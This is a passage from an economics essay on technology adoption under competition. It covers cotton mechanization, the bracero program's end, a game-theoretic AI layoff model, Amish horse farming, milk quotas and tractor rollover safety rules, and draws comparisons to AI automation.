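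But their own estimate of pull is also weak. In their preferred pair of equations, a 1 percent rise in pay reduces the number of pickers growers want by only 0.03 percent. If demand is that rigid, losing workers to factories mostly raises the pay of those who stay and barely reduces hand picking, so pull can explain very little. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a much stronger response. The same equations imply that cheaper machines alone would have cut pickers' pay by 30 percent a year. Pay actually fell by less than 3 percent a year, though the calculation includes other changes that offset the effect of machines. The single-equation estimates avoid this problem, but yields and outside wages rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

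The effect of machine costs is better established than that of outside wages, because it stays large and precise in all versions of Grove and Heinicke's estimates. Cheaper machines were probably the biggest single cause of the decline after 1949, while the importance of outside wages remains uncertain. Before then, the pull of better wages was probably stronger. Farm wages more than doubled after inflation between 1940 and 1946, when growers could not yet buy a mechanical picker. The economic historian Gavin Wright described the 1940s as a decade of pull from better wages and the 1950s as a decade of push from machines.

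On this account, a shortage of workers created much of the demand for the machine, which then displaced many of the workers who had stayed. In *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe*, Jerome (2020) describes how the departure of Black farmworkers raised labor costs in the Mississippi Delta. Planters there responded by promoting mechanization together, through a regional organization called the Delta Council, rather than waiting for a rival to mechanize first. The federal government subsidized the research but gave almost no help to the workers who lost their jobs.

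A federal program and falling cotton prices also contributed to the decline in hand-picked cotton. In four of the years between 1956 and 1964, the program, called the Soil Bank, paid growers to plant grass instead of cotton. Grove and Heinicke estimate that in those years hand-picked cotton fell by at least 13.8 percent a year, after allowing for other causes. The falling price of cotton explains between 3 and 21 percent of the overall decline. The price fell partly because of the treadmill, as growers in the West mechanized early, expanded and put pressure on growers in the East. Synthetic fibers and foreign cotton also lowered the price.

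*Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization* (Heinicke and Grove, 2005) analyzes the two regions separately. Machines reduced the demand for pickers in both, but falling cotton prices and the Soil Bank mattered much more in the South. A southern picker could therefore lose work because of machines in California, even if no local grower had bought one.

Cheaper machines did not force growers to switch quickly. In the Delta in 1949, picking a pound of cotton cost 9.4 cents by machine and 11.8 cents by hand, yet growers took more than 15 years to complete the switch. One reason was that workers still had to thin and weed the crop by hand until the late 1950s, so a planter who dismissed his pickers would have had nobody for this work. In the Southeast, hand picking became about 20 percent cheaper between 1949 and 1964, and machines had no lasting cost advantage until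 1961. Falling pay protected growers who kept their pickers, much as falling horse prices had protected farmers who kept their horses, but this time at the workers' expense.

### A flood and a closed border

Wages, machines and prices all changed gradually in the cotton states, so their effects are hard to separate. Economists have therefore looked for cases where workers left suddenly for reasons unrelated to machines.

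In 1927 the Mississippi River broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Many Black families ended up in refugee camps controlled by white planters, where guards forced some people to work and beat some of those who tried to leave. Planters could apply to the Red Cross to have their workers sent back. Many families left for northern cities anyway.

Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, study 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. They compare flooded and unflooded counties in the same state whose populations and farms had been similar before the flood. The Black share of the population fell by about 14 percent in flooded counties relative to unflooded ones, and it was still lower in 1970. White newcomers replaced many of those who left, but they had better alternatives and cost more to employ.

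Farms in the flooded counties then bought more machinery. By 1930 they had only replaced what the flood destroyed, but by 1940 they had substantially more equipment than farms in similar unflooded counties, and by 1954 they had about 17 more tractors per 100 farms. Farms in the flooded counties also grew larger. The equipment gap widened over time, whereas it should have closed as other counties' equipment wore out if the flood had merely led owners to replace old equipment with new. Counties near other large southern rivers, which had not flooded, showed no similar change.

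The planters do not seem to have gained from losing their workers. Land values did not jump after the flood, as they might have if the loss had pushed planters into a profitable technology they had been overlooking. Planters had tried hard to keep their workers, and they mechanized because they had lost cheap labor.

Growers in the unflooded counties sold cotton in the same market, but for decades they kept more of their workers and bought fewer machines. The difference between the two groups must therefore have come from the supply of labor, not from rivals' machines. But any pressure from a lower cotton price would have affected both groups, so comparing them can't measure it.

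The federal government removed workers on a larger scale when it ended the bracero program on December 31, 1964. Since 1942, the program had brought Mexican men to the United States for seasonal jobs, most of them on farms. At its height it supplied almost half a million workers a year. President Kennedy had said that the program hurt American farm workers, and the government expected their wages and employment to improve once it ended.

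*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) uses the program's records, collected from government archives, to measure how heavily each state relied on braceros. It compares changes in wages and employment between states that lost many braceros and states that lost few or none. In a state where braceros had been 30 percent of seasonal labor, the paper's model predicts that losing them would raise wages by about 12 percent if farmers could not adjust, and by about 3 percent if farmers could add equipment but not change their methods. If farmers could switch to methods that need less labor, wages might not rise.

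Ending the program had no detectable effect on farm wages or on the employment of American farm workers. Clemens and colleagues attribute this largely to farmers adopting labor-saving methods and changing what they grew. In 1965, two economists had predicted that mechanization would cancel almost all of the wage gains.

After the flood and after the bracero program ended, farmers bought machines because they had lost workers. The end of the program cut off every grower's supply of braceros at once, so growers had a reason to mechanize even if no rival had done so. These cases show that a labor shortage can lead to adoption, but not that it explains most of the decline in picking cotton by hand, since machines kept getting cheaper and many workers were still available.

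### The AI Layoff Trap

Why workers leave farm work also affects how much they can spend. A cotton picker who moves to a well-paid factory job buys more, while one who loses his job and can't find another buys less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) builds its model of AI around the sales that businesses lose when laid-off workers spend less.

The model has $N$ identical firms that sell the same product. Each firm starts with the same number of tasks, all done by people, and chooses what share $a$ of them to automate. A worker costs the wage $w$ per task and AI costs $c$, so automating a task saves $s=w-c$. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so automating further becomes steadily harder, and the parameter $k$ measures this friction.

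Workers spend a fraction $\lambda$ of their income on the industry's product. Those who lose their jobs recover a fraction $\eta$ of their lost wages from new jobs or government support. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the product by

$$\ell=\lambda(1-\eta)w.$$

All the firms sell the same amount at the same price, so they share this loss equally. If firm $i$ automates a share $a_i$, its profit per task changes by

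$$s\,a_i-\frac{k}{2}a_i^2-\frac{\ell}{N}\left(a_i+\sum_{j\neq i}a_j\right).$$

The firm keeps everything it saves on wages but bears only one part in $N$ of the lost spending. It automates until the next task would add nothing to its profit:

$$s-\frac{\ell}{N}-k a_i=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a_i=\frac{s-\ell/N}{k}.$$

If all the firms chose one rate together to maximize their joint profit, they would count the whole loss and choose $(s-\ell)/k$.

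Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task, the friction is 1 and there are five firms. Workers spend half their income on the product and recover 30 percent of any wages they lose, so the demand loss is $0.5\times0.7=0.35$. Each firm automates $0.7-0.07=0.63$, or 63 percent of its tasks. Joint profit would be highest if each firm automated $0.7-0.35=0.35$, or 35 percent.

The table gives the change in one firm's profit for every $100 it originally spent on wages.

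| This firm automates | Its rivals automate nothing | Its rivals automate 35% | Its rivals automate 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.00 | -$9.80 | -$17.60 |
| 35% | $15.90 | $6.10 | -$1.70 |
| 63% | $19.80 | $10.00 | $2.20 |

The firm earns less when its rivals automate more. But whatever its rivals do, it earns the most by automating 63 percent, $3.90 more than by automating 35 percent. Automating 63 percent is therefore a dominant strategy, like buying a tractor in the invented wheat market. The rivals' choices appear in the formula only as a fixed loss, which the firm can't reduce by changing its own rate.

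With these numbers, each firm still gains $2.20 from automation, instead of the $6.10 it could have had. If the demand loss were 0.40 instead of 0.35, all the firms would end up slightly worse off than if nobody had automated. Workers lose more, as their total income falls to 56 percent of its original level, compared with about 76 percent if the firms had stopped at 35 percent.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, no firm reacts to any other, although they call this an automation arms race. A firm would automate 63 percent even if it knew its rivals would automate nothing. Rivals matter because they bear most of the lost spending. A monopolist would choose 35 percent, two firms would choose 52.5 percent each, and a very large number of firms would approach 70 percent.

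Rivals that automate can still push a firm that refuses into losses. Suppose each firm begins with a profit of $10 for every $100 it spends on wages. If four firms automate 63 percent of their tasks and a fifth automates none, the fifth loses $7.60 while the others earn $16.60 each. As with the tractor, the firm has an incentive to adopt the technology from the start, and its rivals' adoption later threatens its survival.

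These results depend heavily on the share of income that workers spend on the product they make. Half is far too high for most industries. Bank tellers, for example, don't spend half their pay on banking. If the share is 5 percent, each firm automates about 69 percent of its tasks and the joint optimum is about 67 percent, so the trap nearly disappears. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers also spend less on everything else. That is true, but it also means that the firms in one industry can't solve the problem by holding back together, because most of the benefit would go to other industries.

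The trap also weakens when displaced workers find new income. If they recover 70 percent of their lost wages instead of 30 percent, firms automate 67 percent and the joint optimum is 55 percent. If they recover everything, firms automate at the joint optimum. If they move to better-paid jobs, automation increases spending and firms automate less than the joint optimum. This last case, in which better wages pull workers away, may describe many people who left farms for factories in the 1940s. Cotton pickers who lost their work in the 1950s and stayed in poor rural counties are closer to the workers in the model.

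The basic model also assumes that business owners spend none of their profits on the product. If they spend half, firms automate about 58 percent, still well above 35 percent. Lower wages would make automation less attractive, but each firm would still ignore the losses it causes its rivals.

The paper gives too little attention to prices. In its basic model, firms produce and sell the same amount however much they automate, so a fall in spending only lowers the price, and buyers get the same goods for less money. The paper measures losses by adding up wages and profits, which leaves out this benefit. It acknowledges the problem in the version where AI can raise output, but the problem affects the basic model too.

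When AI lets each firm produce more, a firm that automates can also take sales from the others. Its best choice then does depend on what they do, and firms automate more than in the basic model. This version is closer to what people usually mean when they say competition forces firms to adopt AI. But if all the firms expand equally, none gains market share, and the price falls.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automated tasks could fully close the gap. A voluntary agreement would fail because each firm could earn more by breaking it. That conclusion follows from their model, but they assumed the size of the demand loss and did not measure it.

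### Jobs lost to AI so far

Some companies have already blamed AI for large layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that technology firms laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025, with AI cited as a main cause in more than half the cases. Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

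These announcements show what executives say, and a company that hired too many people has reason to blame AI instead of its own planning. Two 2026 surveys of ordinary firms, the Census study and the four-country survey of executives, show much less change, with few firms reporting any effect on jobs. The productivity and output gains that the surveyed executives expected over the next three years imply about 0.6 percent fewer workers, whereas American farm employment fell by about 1.3 percent a year between 1910 and 1960.

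An economy-wide average can hide large job losses in a few occupations. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite early signs that AI is affecting entry-level workers most. A firm may cut jobs by no longer hiring graduates, without ever announcing a layoff, much as many farms disappeared because no young farmer took over.

The test that economists applied to cotton would also help with AI. If AI is displacing customer-support workers, both their number and their pay should fall relative to similar jobs. If companies are using AI because they can't find enough support workers, pay should rise as the number falls. Layoff counts alone don't show whether AI or a drop in sales caused the layoffs, and they leave out companies that turned to AI because they couldn't fill vacancies.

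To detect the trap itself, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, since cheaper production normally raises profits, at least at first. They expect this mainly in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support. They also say displacement had not yet been large enough to show this pattern, and they describe the trap as a weakness in the economy, not a crisis already under way.

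### Are workers like horses?

People who expect AI to replace most human labor sometimes compare workers to farm horses. Early tractors did only some of a horse's jobs, and an AI system that can do only part of a person's job today may be an early version of one that can do all of it.

The comparison with horses is a reason not to assume that there will always be enough work. Horses stayed as strong as before and became cheaper to buy and feed, but farmers still stopped using them, because even a cheap horse was worth keeping only if its work paid for its upkeep. People could face the same problem if AI could do everything they do for less than they need to live on.

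The tractor affected people and horses very differently. Between 1910 and 1960, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell by about seven eighths, while farm employment fell by roughly half. People could drive the tractors, and those who left could learn other jobs. Horses were useful for little besides pulling and carrying, and cities were giving them up too. The number of horses off farms fell from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

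Whether people keep this advantage depends on how many kinds of work AI takes over, and how quickly. A cotton picker could move to a factory because the picking machine couldn't do factory work. If AI replaces an office worker, the same system may also be able to do the next job she applies for. The comparison with horses becomes more accurate as AI becomes more general, although physical work may remain open to people for longer.

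Unlike horses, people also earn and spend money. But farmers still lost some customers as machines replaced horses. In 1915 feeding horses and mules in cities and mines took the crops from about 14 million acres, and by 1930 this had fallen to about 2 million. A city delivery company that replaced its horses with a truck saved money on feed, but farmers lost those sales. This resembles the AI Layoff Trap, except that the loss fell on farmers rather than on other delivery companies. The loss could be much larger when machines replace people, because workers' wages pay for a large share of what firms sell.

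People can also own shares in the companies that automate, and they can vote for taxes and income support. Both could protect them even if their labor lost most of its value, but workers don't always have these protections. When cotton-picking machines arrived in the South, many Black workers could not vote, and government money went mainly to the growers.

People kept buying some horses because they wanted a horse and not just its pulling power. In 1999 the United States had about 5.3 million horses, mostly for riding and sport. Some human work is similar, since people may keep paying to watch human athletes or to have a person care for their children. Nobody knows how many such jobs there would be, or how well they would pay if everyone else were looking for one.

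## Producers who refused and stayed in business

Some North American farmers have now worked their fields without tractors for a century. Most Amish farmers still use horses or mules for fieldwork, and they sell milk and grain in the same markets as neighbors who drive tractors. Their experience bears on the third step in the argument that competition forces adoption, which is that producers who don't adopt have no protected way to stay out.

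The Amish are a Christian group that began in a reform movement in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish live in North America, 32 percent more than in 2017. Few outsiders join. The growth comes from families that average five or more children, at least 85 percent of whom join the church as young adults. Old Order Mennonites, a related group who also travel by horse and buggy, number more than 45,000, according to the directories collected in Elizabethtown College's *Old Order Mennonites (Horse-and-Buggy)* (2026).

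### What these churches refuse, and how they decide

The Amish reject television and personal computers outright, but Elizabethtown College's *Technology* points out that they readily buy gas grills, shop tools and some farm equipment. Some keep a tractor at the barn but won't use it in the field. In most settlements, dairy farmers use mechanical milkers and cooling tanks.

Mennonite groups have different rules on tractors. The Groffdale Conference, the largest, with about 25,000 people, lets its farmers use tractors with steel wheels, which work in a field but are impractical for driving to town. The Stauffer Mennonites, with about 4,400 people, farm only with horses.

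Amish farmers have given practical reasons for refusing tractors, including that tractors "don't make manure" and that they pack down the soil, according to Amish America's *Why do Amish restrict tractor use?* More generally, the historian Steven Nolt writes in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that the main danger the Amish see in technology is that it makes people independent of one another. They therefore often allow access to a machine but forbid owning it. For example, a man who may not own a car can hire a driver, because he still has to ask someone for a ride.

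The local congregation, or church district, makes these decisions. Twice a year, before communion, its members review their rules, and every baptized man and woman has an equal vote. Anyone who wants a change must argue for it. Members can also reverse an earlier choice. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, for example, installed telephones in the early 1900s and disconnected them together in 1910, after gossip over the lines caused quarrels.

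Competition does come up when the Amish discuss technology. During and after the 2009 recession, Amish business owners argued that they were losing customers because they were hard to reach. Nolt visited districts in three states that had settled on a cordless phone that connects through the cellular network but can't send texts or access the internet, which the church feared. Members who owned cell phones gave them up, and the cordless phone gave businesses most of what they needed to compete.

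Amish people don't always follow their church's rules on technology. In *How the Amish Let Technology In Without Letting It Take Over*, Lindsay Ems, who studied Amish communities for three years, recounts repeatedly meeting people who owned cell phones against their church's rule. Communities also sometimes relax the rules. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that an Amish community in Oklahoma had voted to allow tractors. One farmer who was selling his land thought as many as 10 of the 26 families might leave.

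Levins wanted farmers to decide together whether to use a new technology, and Amish districts do roughly that. But Amish farmers are too few to keep the price of milk or corn from falling, so they still have to stay in business at the price that tractor farms have set.

### Whether farming with horses pays

*Horse and Human Labor Estimates for Amish Farms* (2007) compares budgets for horse farms with Ohio State University's standard budgets for farms with tractors. The labor figures for the horse farms come from group interviews with Amish farmers in one Ohio settlement. The returns below are what remains to pay for the farmer's own labor and management. The last two columns show these returns per hour of labor.

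| Crop | Return per acre, horses | Return per acre, tractors | Hours per acre, horses | Hours per acre, tractors | Return per hour, horses | Return per hour, tractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grains | $126 | $28 | 12 | 3.5 | $10.50 | $8.00 |
| Alfalfa hay | $233 | $124 | 25 | 6.5 | $9.32 | $19.08 |
| Corn | $65 | -$9 | 17 | 3.6 | $3.82 | -$2.50 |

A farm worked with horses earns more per acre than one worked with tractors, mainly because it spends less. All the crop equipment on a typical Amish farm cost about $24,000, and a draft horse cost $2.30 a day to own and keep. But the work takes three to five times as long. On a typical Amish rotation of 50 acres, the family would earn about $7,500 a year from its crops for 920 hours of work, or roughly $8 an hour. With tractor methods, the same land would earn only about $2,800, but in so much less time that the farmer would make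 nearly $12 an hour. He would need far more land, or a job in town, to make a living.

Dairy farms show a similar result. *Horses vs. Tractors?* (Ifft and Yang, 2020) uses a 2018 survey of 27 Amish or Old Order Mennonite dairy farms and 305 conventional ones. The Amish and Mennonite farms produced 17 percent less milk per cow but earned $346 per cow, against $83 on the conventional farms. They could break even at a milk price of $16.20 per hundred pounds, while the conventional farms needed $17.70. They spent $1.16 less per hundred pounds of milk on labor, family living and income tax.

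The sample is small, and some of the Mennonites in it may have used steel-wheeled tractors. The figures are also per cow. A family with 50 cows at $346 each earns $17,300, about what a conventional farm would have made from 208 cows. Return on assets was nearly the same for the two groups, at 1.43 and 1.51 percent. Ifft and Yang conclude that families who put a low value on their own labor can make up for less efficient technology.

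An older study, Stinner's *Integrating Quality of Life, Economic, and Environmental Issues*, found a wider gap. Three Amish farms in Holmes County, Ohio, kept 54 percent of their gross income as cash profit, compared with 17 percent for four other dairy farms. But Stinner's team picked the Amish families for their commitment to sustainable farming, and the comparison leaves out the value of family labor, which accounts for most of the cost of refusing a tractor.

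A farmer who borrows heavily loses much of this protection. The Associated Press's *Under pressure, Amish farmers begin to exit dairy business* describes Elmer Petersheim, a Lancaster County dairy farmer who had invested in cows and machinery for 17 years. After low milk prices in seven of the previous eight years, he was in debt and unsure how long he could continue.

In Wisconsin, the number of Amish dairy herds grew until early 2018, while the state was losing dairy farms. Then milk prices stayed low, and by November 2019 the Amish had lost 165 of their 1,160 herds, or one in seven. Cross (2021), in *Dairy Woes in Wisconsin*, found that communities that shipped milk in cans were more likely to give up dairying, unless they ran their own cheese factory. Most modern dairies want milk from a refrigerated tank. The Amish had anticipated the problem to some extent, and Roberts (2010), in *Wisconsin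 Land Use Megatrends*, counted six cheese factories that they had bought or built by 2009. A farmer without one nearby could have no buyer for his milk, even if he was willing to accept a low income.

### Most Amish men no longer farm

In 1965, 71 percent of the men in the Amish settlement in Holmes County, Ohio, farmed or worked on farms. By 2025, 11.4 percent of household heads did, and carpentry and construction were the most common work, according to Amish America's *6 Things You Probably Didn't Know About Ohio's Largest Amish Community*. The share who farm is 41 percent in Lancaster County, about 15 percent in the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana and 5.5 percent in Geauga County, Ohio. Elizabethtown College's *Occupations* calls the move out of farming the biggest change in Amish society in the last century. Some Amish men now assemble recreational vehicles in factories.

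Population growth accounts for most of this decline, which might otherwise suggest that farming with horses had failed. The Holmes County settlement grew from 13 church districts in 1920 to nearly 270 today. At a steady rate, that would make it between five and six times as large in 2025 as in 1965. If the number of farmers had not changed, their share would have fallen from 71 percent to about 12 or 13 percent. So the settlement may have nearly as many farmers as it did 60 years ago, along with many sons and grandsons who never got a farm. Ericksen (1980) described the same pattern in Lancaster County, where men had been moving into other work since 1950 because farms were getting harder to obtain.

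Leaving farming doesn't seem to have made the Amish poor. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* (2024) reports that household incomes of 27-year-olds from poorer homes in Holmes County rose by 24 percent between 2005 and 2019, more than in any other American county. The Amish make up a little under half of the county, so the figure also includes their non-Amish neighbors.

The new trades also put pressure on church rules on technology. Nolt observes that restrictions loosen with distance from the home, so a church that forbids power tools in a home workshop may let a building contractor use them on a job site far away. The Amish have been strictest about technology in the home and the school, where they care most about its effects.

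Some groups have kept farming. Reid's *Old Order Mennonites in New York* describes a Groffdale settlement of more than 570 households that runs 99 percent of the dairy farms in its area, with herds less than half the state's average size. Its members also run a produce auction and nearly 50 businesses that supply or service farms. Cross's *Occupation Patterns of Amish Settlements in Wisconsin* (2018) reports that 58 percent of Amish households in Wisconsin, where land is cheaper than in the older eastern settlements, worked in some kind of farming in the years before the milk crisis.

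Very few other farmers could copy this, because it takes a large family willing to work for little, neighbors who help with the harvest, and a belief strong enough to make the sacrifice worthwhile. An ordinary farmer in 1950 who wanted to keep his horses only because he liked them had none of these.

### Buyers who pay for the refusal

An Amish farmer usually gets the ordinary price for his milk. An organic farmer asks buyers to pay more because he doesn't use synthetic fertilizers or most pesticides. Buyers can't see the difference in the milk, so he depends on a label they trust. The United States has had national rules for the word "organic" since 2002. Organic milk often costs at least 50 percent more than ordinary milk in American stores, and organic products make up about 6 percent of the country's food sales.

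The size of that market limits how many farmers it can protect. Suppose a tenth of the farms in the invented wheat market keep their horses, and some buyers will pay extra for horse-grown wheat. Once tractors have pushed the price down to $0.80 a bushel, the horse farms need an extra $0.10 a bushel to break even. If these buyers want only 5 percent of the wheat, about half the horse farms must sell at the ordinary price, or all of them must accept a smaller premium.

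The premium can also take a lot of work to earn. Fortune's *After an early boom, organic farming is falling* (2025) quotes a New York farmer, Shannon Ratcliff, who blames the decline in organic farming partly on an Iowa farmer who sold ordinary grain as organic. After that case came to light in 2018, inspections and paperwork increased for everyone. Ratcliff's business partner also drives to Manhattan every week to sell their meat and eggs.

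A small market often has few buyers, too. According to The Bullvine, a dairy trade site, the milk companies Horizon Organic and Maple Hill dropped 135 organic farms in the Northeast in 2021 and 2022. A farmer who loses his organic buyer may be able to sell his milk as ordinary milk, but he still has the costs of an organic farm. Organic Valley, a farmer-owned cooperative, says it took in some Pennsylvania farms that had lost their market at short notice.

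Dairy farmers who refused the hormone rBST were even more successful. rBST is a synthetic version of a hormone that cows produce naturally, and injecting it typically raises a cow's milk output by a tenth or more. When the Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1993, it seemed to be just the kind of technology that the treadmill would force farmers to adopt. The agency found no significant difference between milk from treated and untreated cows, but many shoppers disliked the idea of using the hormone, and dairies began labeling cartons of milk from untreated cows.

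Around 2008 the supermarket chains Kroger and Walmart stopped using milk from hormone-treated cows in their own brands. Farmers who supplied such brands had to give up the hormone to keep their buyer, so competition worked against the technology. Canada had refused to approve the hormone in 1999, and the European Union banned it.

Refusing rBST was also much cheaper than farming organically. A farmer gave up some milk, but he saved the cost of the injections and didn't have to change his fields or feed. Once most of his rivals had stopped using rBST too, he no longer needed a premium. Shoppers brought this about without persuading thousands of farmers individually, because they bought their milk through a few large retailers.

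### Milk quotas in Canada

Canada protects its dairy farmers by limiting how much milk each may sell. Since the 1970s a farmer has needed quota, a license to sell a set amount, and high tariffs keep out most foreign milk. A farmer who finds a way to get more milk from his cows can't sell the extra unless he obtains more quota. This removes the main pressure behind the treadmill, in which adopters' extra output lowers prices and pushes other farmers to adopt too.

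Even so, Canada has lost roughly half of its dairy farms since 2003, or about 3 percent a year. Investigate Midwest's *Milk production is up despite decades-long decline in US dairy farms* (2026) reports that the United States has lost an average of more than 2,100 dairy farms a year over the same period, while producing more milk. In total, the United States has lost about two thirds of the dairy farms it had in 2003, or 5 percent a year. The average Canadian herd has about 100 cows, less than a third of the American average.

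Competition still pushes farmers to adopt new technology under quotas, but more slowly. A farmer with lower costs makes more from each gallon, so he can offer more for a neighbor's quota, much as a tractor farmer could offer more for a neighbor's land. The neighbor at least gets paid for leaving. Canada's official milk price also depends partly on farmers' production costs, so when most farms become cheaper to run, the price eventually falls.

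The quotas account for only part of the difference between the two countries. Much American milk production moved to huge herds in western states such as California and Idaho, and Canada had no similar region to move to. American dairies can also expand by exporting. Canadian shoppers pay for the protection through higher prices at the store, and new farmers pay for it when they buy their quota, which often costs more than the cows.

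### What keeps refusal possible

The last horse farm in the invented wheat market loses $0.10 on each bushel. Buyers who value horse-grown wheat could cover the loss by paying more, or the farmer could absorb it by counting his family's labor at a lower wage, as many Amish families in effect do. If he had no bank debt, he could carry on for years at a price that would ruin a neighbor with a mortgage, although being debt-free wouldn't raise his income.

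If quotas held the price at $1.00, the farmer without a tractor would keep his $100 profit. A tractor farm limited to 1,000 bushels would make $300, so he would still be tempted to buy a tractor, but his rivals' tractors would no longer reduce his profit.

A rule against tractors would help only if it covered most sellers in the same market. If it covered 5 percent of farms and all the others bought tractors, the price would fall to $0.81 instead of $0.80, and each horse farm would lose $90 instead of $100. So a rule in one county does little for a wheat farmer, though it can do much more for a barber, whose customers won't travel far.

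### Refusing AI

Some writers now sell their work as human-made. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books, which still allows small uses of AI such as checking spelling. The mark is evidence that writers expect readers to care, but not that readers will pay more. It relies largely on the author's word, because nobody can reliably tell from a finished novel whether a machine drafted it, whereas an organic inspector can test a field for pesticides. If dishonest sellers can use such labels as easily as honest ones, any price premium will probably disappear.

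A freelance translator who works without AI may be able to stay in business much as an Amish family does. Her work mainly requires her own time, so she can accept lower pay per hour, especially if she has no debts. But the Amish farmer's community shares his work and respects his choice, while she probably has to manage alone.

Contracts and laws can bind many competitors at once. The agreement that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023 barred studios from requiring writers to use AI and from crediting AI as a writer. It covered the major studios together, so none could gain on the others by ignoring it. But it did not bind people who make videos for the internet, who compete for the same viewers.

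Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars companies from offering therapy by AI and reserves treatment decisions for licensed professionals. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. The law protects therapists from competing clinics that would replace their staff with software, but much less from general chatbots that people talk to at home about their problems without anyone calling it therapy.

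Fixed fees could work like a milk quota. US federal courts pay freelance interpreters set daily rates, so an interpreter who works without AI doesn't earn less per day when a colleague uses it to prepare faster. But a court that let AI interpret some hearings would hire fewer interpreters.

Few large companies seem to have refused AI outright, though some have scaled back their use of it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant.

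The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The employees' union objected that call volume was rising, and managers were offering overtime to keep up. In August the bank apologized and let the workers keep their jobs. It had misjudged how much work the system would save, and the union gave the employees a way to contest the mistake before they left.

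## Tractor rollovers: adopting a machine without adopting its safety equipment

Few farmers could refuse the tractor as the Amish did, but buying one did not determine how safely they used it. A tractor can tip over and crush its driver. By the 1960s engineers knew how to prevent most of these deaths, yet in 1993 only 38 percent of tractors on American farms had the necessary equipment. If farmers went without it because their rivals did, that would support the argument's fourth step, that competition forces people to use a technology unsafely as well as adopt it.

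### How a tractor overturns

A tractor's weight sits high, so it can roll sideways when a wheel drops into a ditch. It can also rear up and fall backward while climbing a slope, especially with equipment mounted high on it. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Rollover* (2011), tractors usually roll over too fast for the driver to get clear. Inventors tried a switch that cut the engine when the tractor began to tip, but it reacted too slowly. In New Zealand, half of the fatal rollovers happened on flat ground or slight slopes, where drivers may be less careful.

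A rollover protective structure is a strong bar, frame or cab around the driver's seat. When the tractor tips sideways, the structure hits the ground and usually stops the tractor on its side. If the tractor keeps rolling, the structure keeps the tractor's weight off the driver. A seat belt holds the driver inside the protected space. Without one, the driver can fall out and end up under the tractor or the structure.

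Myers, Cole and Westneat (2009), in *Injury severity related to overturn characteristics of tractors*, used a survey of about 6,000 Kentucky farm operators, who described their most recent overturn if they had had one. Drivers died in 24 of 443 overturns (about 5 percent) without a rollover protective structure and in 1 of 92 with one, and that driver was not wearing a seat belt. A single death is too few for a precise rate, and the survey probably missed some farms that had closed after a fatal accident. According to NYCAMH's *Scaling Efforts to Save Lives Through the National ROPS Rebate Program*, the structures are 99 percent effective at preventing injury or death with a seat belt and 70 percent effective without one.

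### Sweden required protection

In 1959 Sweden became the first country to require rollover protective structures on new tractors. From 1965 the requirement also covered older tractors if employees drove them. New tractors needed a full cab from 1970, and by 1981 all tractors did. Farmers resisted strongly, but inspectors enforced the rules. This account comes from *Sweden's Thirty-year Experience with Tractor Rollovers* (Springfeldt, Thorson and Lee, 1998).

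| Period | Tractors with protection (estimated) | Rollover deaths per year | Deaths per year per 100,000 tractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–60 | 6% | 25 | 15 |
| 1961–65 | 26% | 20 | 9 |
| 1966–70 | 49% | 9 | 3.6 |
| 1971–75 | 68% | 9 | 3.5 |
| 1976–80 | 80% | 4 | 1.4 |
| 1981–85 | 88% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1986–90 | 93% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The number of tractors doubled over these years, while deaths fell from 25 a year to a single death in five years. The protective structures probably don't explain the whole decline. Between the late 1950s and the late 1960s, the share of tractors without protection fell by a little under half, but the death rate fell by about three quarters. Newer tractors had a lower center of gravity, and drivers may have had better training. Farmers also kept more tractors in reserve, and drove those much less. If the reserve tractors were mostly older, unprotected ones, farmers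 did more of their driving in protected tractors than the table suggests.

Denmark began requiring protection on new tractors about ten years after Sweden, and its yearly death rate fell from 30 to 2 per 100,000 tractors, according to *Tractors and Rollover Protection in the United States* (Murphy, Myers and colleagues, 2010). Norway's rate fell from about 24 to 4. Finland acted at about the same time as Denmark but had worse results, so passing a law did not guarantee success. Thelin's *Rollover Fatalities* credits information and education as well as legislation for the Nordic decline.

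Murphy and colleagues write that Sweden combined its laws with financial incentives. But Springfeldt and colleagues, two of whom worked in Sweden, say that farmers received no compensation for the extra cost of a tractor with rollover protection.

### The United States left most farmers to choose

American engineers had the technology early too. In 1960 North Dakota's highway department put roll bars on all 190 of the tractors it used to mow roadsides. Six of them overturned in the next two years, and no driver died.

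Farmers were slower to adopt rollover protective structures. Manufacturers sold them as an optional extra from 1966 to the late 1970s, and then as equipment buyers could ask to leave off. The structures added to the price of the tractor, and many buyers declined them. In 1985 manufacturers began fitting them to all new tractors under a voluntary industry standard.

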